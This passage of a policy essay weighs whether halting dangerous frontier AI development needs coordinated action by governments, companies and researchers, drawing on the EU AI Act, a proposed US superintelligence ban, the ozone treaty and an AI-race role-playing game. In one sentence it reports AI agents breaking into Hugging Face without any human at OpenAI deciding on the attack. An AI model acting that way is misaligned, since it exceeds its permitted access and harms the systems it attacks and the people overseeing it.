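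Suppose ten organisations each want to start a forbidden run. Governments stop 80 per cent of attempts, commercial incentives stop 50 per cent and staff refusals stop 20 per cent, all independently.

| Safeguards | Chance that a given run goes ahead | Chance that at least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 8% | 57% |
| All except staff refusals | 10% | 65% |
| All except commercial incentives | 16% | 83% |
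| All except governments | 40% | 99% |
| Only a law that stops 99% of attempts | 1% | 10% |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how each level can help without being necessary. A very effective law alone would work better than three unreliable safeguards together. The example also overstates the benefit of combining safeguards, because it assumes they are independent and real ones are not. A government that depends on a company may enforce the law weakly against it, and a state project gives people fewer opportunities to refuse.

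### Whether law can bind everyone else

The main challenge to the third premise is that governments can already give orders to companies and researchers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself, and make a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $60 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion, the same amount a six-week delay cost the company that waited alone in the earlier example.

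The European Commission's powers under the AI Act apply to American companies that want European customers. They give the Commission much less control over a model that a company develops abroad and uses only internally, and the Act exempts military systems.

California, New York and Illinois have their own AI laws. California's requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law gives officials a general power to stop a training run. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered faster implementation of a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

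The federal government has asked for less. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Stanton (2026) reports that legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans and that Democrats could pass a bill after they take over Congress in January (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). President Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

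A federal law could loosen the rules if it replaced stricter state laws. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in many areas, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). He would also keep existing civil liability, so a company that obeyed every AI rule could still owe compensation for damage caused by its carelessness.

The most sweeping federal proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would also monitor frontier systems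 at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that evaded the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Such a law would bind researchers as well as companies. An engineer who disagreed with the ban would have a strong reason to obey it, whatever colleagues thought. Researchers can also help bring about such a law. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind.

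The bill would still need a workable definition of superintelligence. The sponsors' summary says it covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The Los Angeles Times describes it as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability. A model about as good as people at most tasks would be illegal under the first wording and perhaps legal under the second. Companies will probably want to build such a model next. Both versions also cover systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

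Because American law cannot bind a Chinese state project, the bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and to using measures such as export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. Sanders compares this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. If every state able to host a frontier project signed a treaty and enforced a law like this one at home, governments would have bound both companies and researchers. The third premise therefore isn't strictly true, and its defenders have to rely on the words "reliably" and "in time".

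They have a good case on timing. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and waited more than five years for its powers over general-purpose models. In September 2026 Amodei warned that powerful misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage within six to twelve months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If he is right, a law that takes five years will come too late. But legislatures can act quickly after a shock. The US Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although many people later regretted parts of it. Whether a law passes in time may therefore depend on whether a frightening but survivable accident happens first.

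### Why governments may hesitate

Governments may be unwilling to use such powers against companies they depend on. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) explains this reluctance through international political economy, the study of how states and markets influence each other. States compete for power, and large companies supply technology that provides it, so governments tend to remove obstacles for those companies.

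Reis takes an example from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. American companies came to dominate the flow of information over the internet, which gave the US government great powers of surveillance. The government preferred to leave the internet in private hands and exploit this advantage rather than regulate it with other states. Reis sees a similar preference in the United States and China today, where several official policies put AI innovation ahead of governance.

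Existing laws partly support Reis's argument. The European Union has claimed some of the strongest powers over general-purpose models, and it has few frontier developers to lose. California fits the argument less well, because it regulates frontier developers even though most of the American ones are based there. But its penalties are tiny compared with the developers' revenue.

Reis concludes that action by AI workers should complement regulation, not replace it. Reis proposes working with them to design tools or practices that would help them consider whose interests their work serves and what resistance is possible from within. Over time this might produce a critical mass, the minimum number of people needed to start collective action.

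The position paper doesn't test whether this would work. It also acknowledges that resistance among AI workers seems to have declined in recent years. Reis gives good reasons to doubt that governments will act alone, but much weaker reasons to expect workers to supply what is missing. A government that depended on a company for military strength might also be quick to suppress a refusal to work there.

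### Companies or researchers without a treaty

The four biggest American laboratories could slow frontier AI development without any treaty, but only while they kept their lead over China. A longer slowdown would have to include Chinese developers, who could hardly join without Beijing's consent, so the companies' agreement would then depend on a government.

The chip suppliers Nvidia, TSMC and ASML have so few rivals that they could, in principle, enforce a common rule across the whole industry without a treaty, by refusing to supply any developer that broke it. This possibility means that coordination at all three levels is not strictly necessary, but it is unlikely to happen. The suppliers would lose sales, developers would keep the chips they already had, and China's own chip industry would gain customers. The American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments would also want to influence the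 decision.

Researchers acting alone would find it even harder to impose a global rule. Suppose 5,000 people worldwide can do frontier work and one determined project needs 300 of them. More than 94 per cent would have to refuse before that project ran short of staff. In the AI Impacts survey, only 34 per cent of researchers wanted slower progress. A smaller group could still delay a particular company by leaving at a bad moment, which might give a government time to act. That would not be a global rule, because the project could hire people who had not refused.

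### Three imaginary worlds

Changing one feature of the AI industry at a time shows how much of the argument depends on present conditions.

If each government with frontier developers merged them into one public project and banned private ones, no companies would compete to build frontier models. The second premise would then no longer apply to companies, and nobody would have to adjust their incentives. States could still race each other, and researchers could still leak information, leave or refuse to work. If all the states then merged their projects into one, rivalry between them would largely disappear too. A single project would put enormous power in very few hands, but the example shows that economic coordination is necessary only while firms compete.

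If AI systems did all the work of frontier researchers and engineers, the second premise would no longer apply to researchers. They could no longer break the rule by taking their skills elsewhere, or protect it by refusing to work. States and companies would still have to coordinate, but fewer people inside the projects could warn others about cheating. AI systems might also have to be counted among those able to break the rule. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without anyone at OpenAI deciding on the attack.

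**Capability cheap enough for thousands of groups.** If a dangerous model cost as little as a car, a rule that failed at the first breach would almost certainly fail. Suppose each group had a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking it in a given year. With 10 groups, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 per cent, but with 3,000 it would be 95 per cent. The odds may be worse than this, because each group's restraint achieves less as the number of groups grows, while the temptation stays the same. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, takes this point from earlier work in game theory. (The paper also claims to measure how much harder AI is to govern than nuclear weapons, but it is a preliminary work by one person, and its index deserves little weight.)

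In this third world, the first premise would have to be dropped. Only a strategy that survived breaches would be useful, for instance one that strengthened defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Coordination among today's governments, companies and researchers could help with that, but it could not prevent the dangerous models from existing.

None of these worlds exists yet, so they refute only the strict claim. But the second and third are becoming more plausible. AI is already doing more of the research, and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, so a strategy that needs all three levels in 2026 may not need them all in 2036.

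### How the ozone treaty came about

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best example of a worldwide limit on a profitable technology. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. States, companies and scientists all contributed, in different ways and at different times.

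Scientists identified the threat to the ozone layer before governments acted. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their theory that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Four years later the United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans, but many other countries did much less. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which made the danger much easier to believe.

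CFC producers were late to support limits. DuPont, the largest, resisted further regulation for years before it backed international limits in 1986, partly because it feared that the United States would otherwise restrict American companies alone. The next year 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont did not promise to stop making them until 1988, after the treaty and another scientific assessment. In 1990 governments agreed on a complete phase-out and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for it, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol.

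The companies did not need a separate agreement among themselves because the treaty did most of the economic coordination. It limited DuPont and its foreign rivals together, so none of them could win the market by continuing as before, and it created demand for substitutes that DuPont could sell. Trade restrictions made it expensive for countries to stay out of the treaty.

Scientists provided evidence, built agreement on the facts and monitored the results. But they did not sustain the rule by refusing to work for CFC producers or shunning colleagues who did. The Montreal Protocol therefore seems to have succeeded with very little reputational coordination, which casts doubt on the claim that a worldwide rule always needs all three levels.

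One can still argue that AI needs all three levels because it differs from CFCs. AI researchers can, at least for now, withhold scarce skills from companies or break a rule by taking secret knowledge to another country. Chemists could do neither, because CFCs were an old and well-understood product. CFCs also brought in only a small part of DuPont's revenue, while nearly all of Anthropic's comes from AI, and nobody has a harmless substitute for a more capable model.

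The treaty also remained effective despite cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the world's total emissions, so one group of illegal factories could delay the layer's recovery but not destroy the layer. The first premise is therefore false for ozone. As in the comparison with the nuclear treaty, whether it is true for AI depends on whether a single uncontrolled system could do irreversible harm.

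### States that race through companies

The levels can also hinder one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the US and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years, during which the teams choose policies and divide up their research effort, and they may keep their choices secret. Towards the end, dice rolls help decide whether the advanced AI they have built is safe.

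In most games, the governments raced by funding companies, buying their services or forming partnerships with them, which made the companies stronger and harder to restrain later. American companies often acted without telling their government, while the Chinese government and company teams tended to sit at the same table and plan together without being told to.

Teams in the games found cooperation difficult and usually cooperated only when a government made them, through a partnership or nationalisation. In the few games where parties agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Nationalisation combined with an international agreement gave the best chance of a good result, though deception ended some of these agreements too. A change of US president from a Democrat to a Republican also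 tended to destroy the trust that agreements depended on.

The company teams spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was while neglecting it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait, but no team ever delayed because of safety concerns.

These results come from the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game and wrote the paper. They had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators also decided which of the players' freely chosen actions succeeded, so their beliefs about the AI race may have shaped what happened. Players had nothing real to lose, and actual companies have been somewhat more careful, since OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in 2026, although neither has yet faced the final decision that the game presents.

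The game also has no team of researchers, and researchers' skills are part of a resource that the other teams compete to acquire. The games therefore offer some evidence on how governments and companies affect each other, but none on whether researchers are necessary. Early experiments included other kinds of team, but those with neither research capacity nor authority over it rarely changed the outcome. Real AI researchers have research capacity, so this result provides little evidence about them.

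### Who should move first

Amodei would start with companies. In his September essay, he argued that companies should set standards together, alongside regulation, because laws take time and AI advances quickly. The second of his three steps was originally an agreement among companies, but by November he described it as a joint task for democratic governments and industry. He may only have been summarising, but the new wording gives governments a larger role.

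In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed how to manage it. Karpf also argues that regulation shapes market incentives by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. On that view, regulation should come before coordination among companies, because the rules they compete under make them race.

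Sanders and Casar would begin with a national ban and then seek agreements abroad. Gruetzemacher and colleagues put more weight on early talks between states. In their games, negotiations that began near the end, under time pressure, usually failed to satisfy both sides. They think the best chance is to recognise the problem early, build trust over years and eventually sign treaties with strict verification of both states and companies. Governments could therefore need to start talking at the outset, even if a treaty is the last step.

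These sequences are partly compatible, since evaluators can work inside companies while Congress debates a bill and diplomats discuss definitions. The disagreement is about what should happen if one step stalls. Amodei's plan gives companies something useful to do when governments are slow, but it cannot bind a company that declines to take part. A national law could bind that company, but it would slow only the developers it covers.

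The ozone case offers some support for starting with national law. The threat of further American restrictions gave DuPont a reason to want the same limits on its foreign competitors, which helped turn it from an opponent of international rules into a supporter. A US law that slowed AI developers could have a similar effect, because they would gain from a treaty that also slowed their Chinese rivals. But they would also gain from repealing the law, and would probably pursue whichever looked easier.
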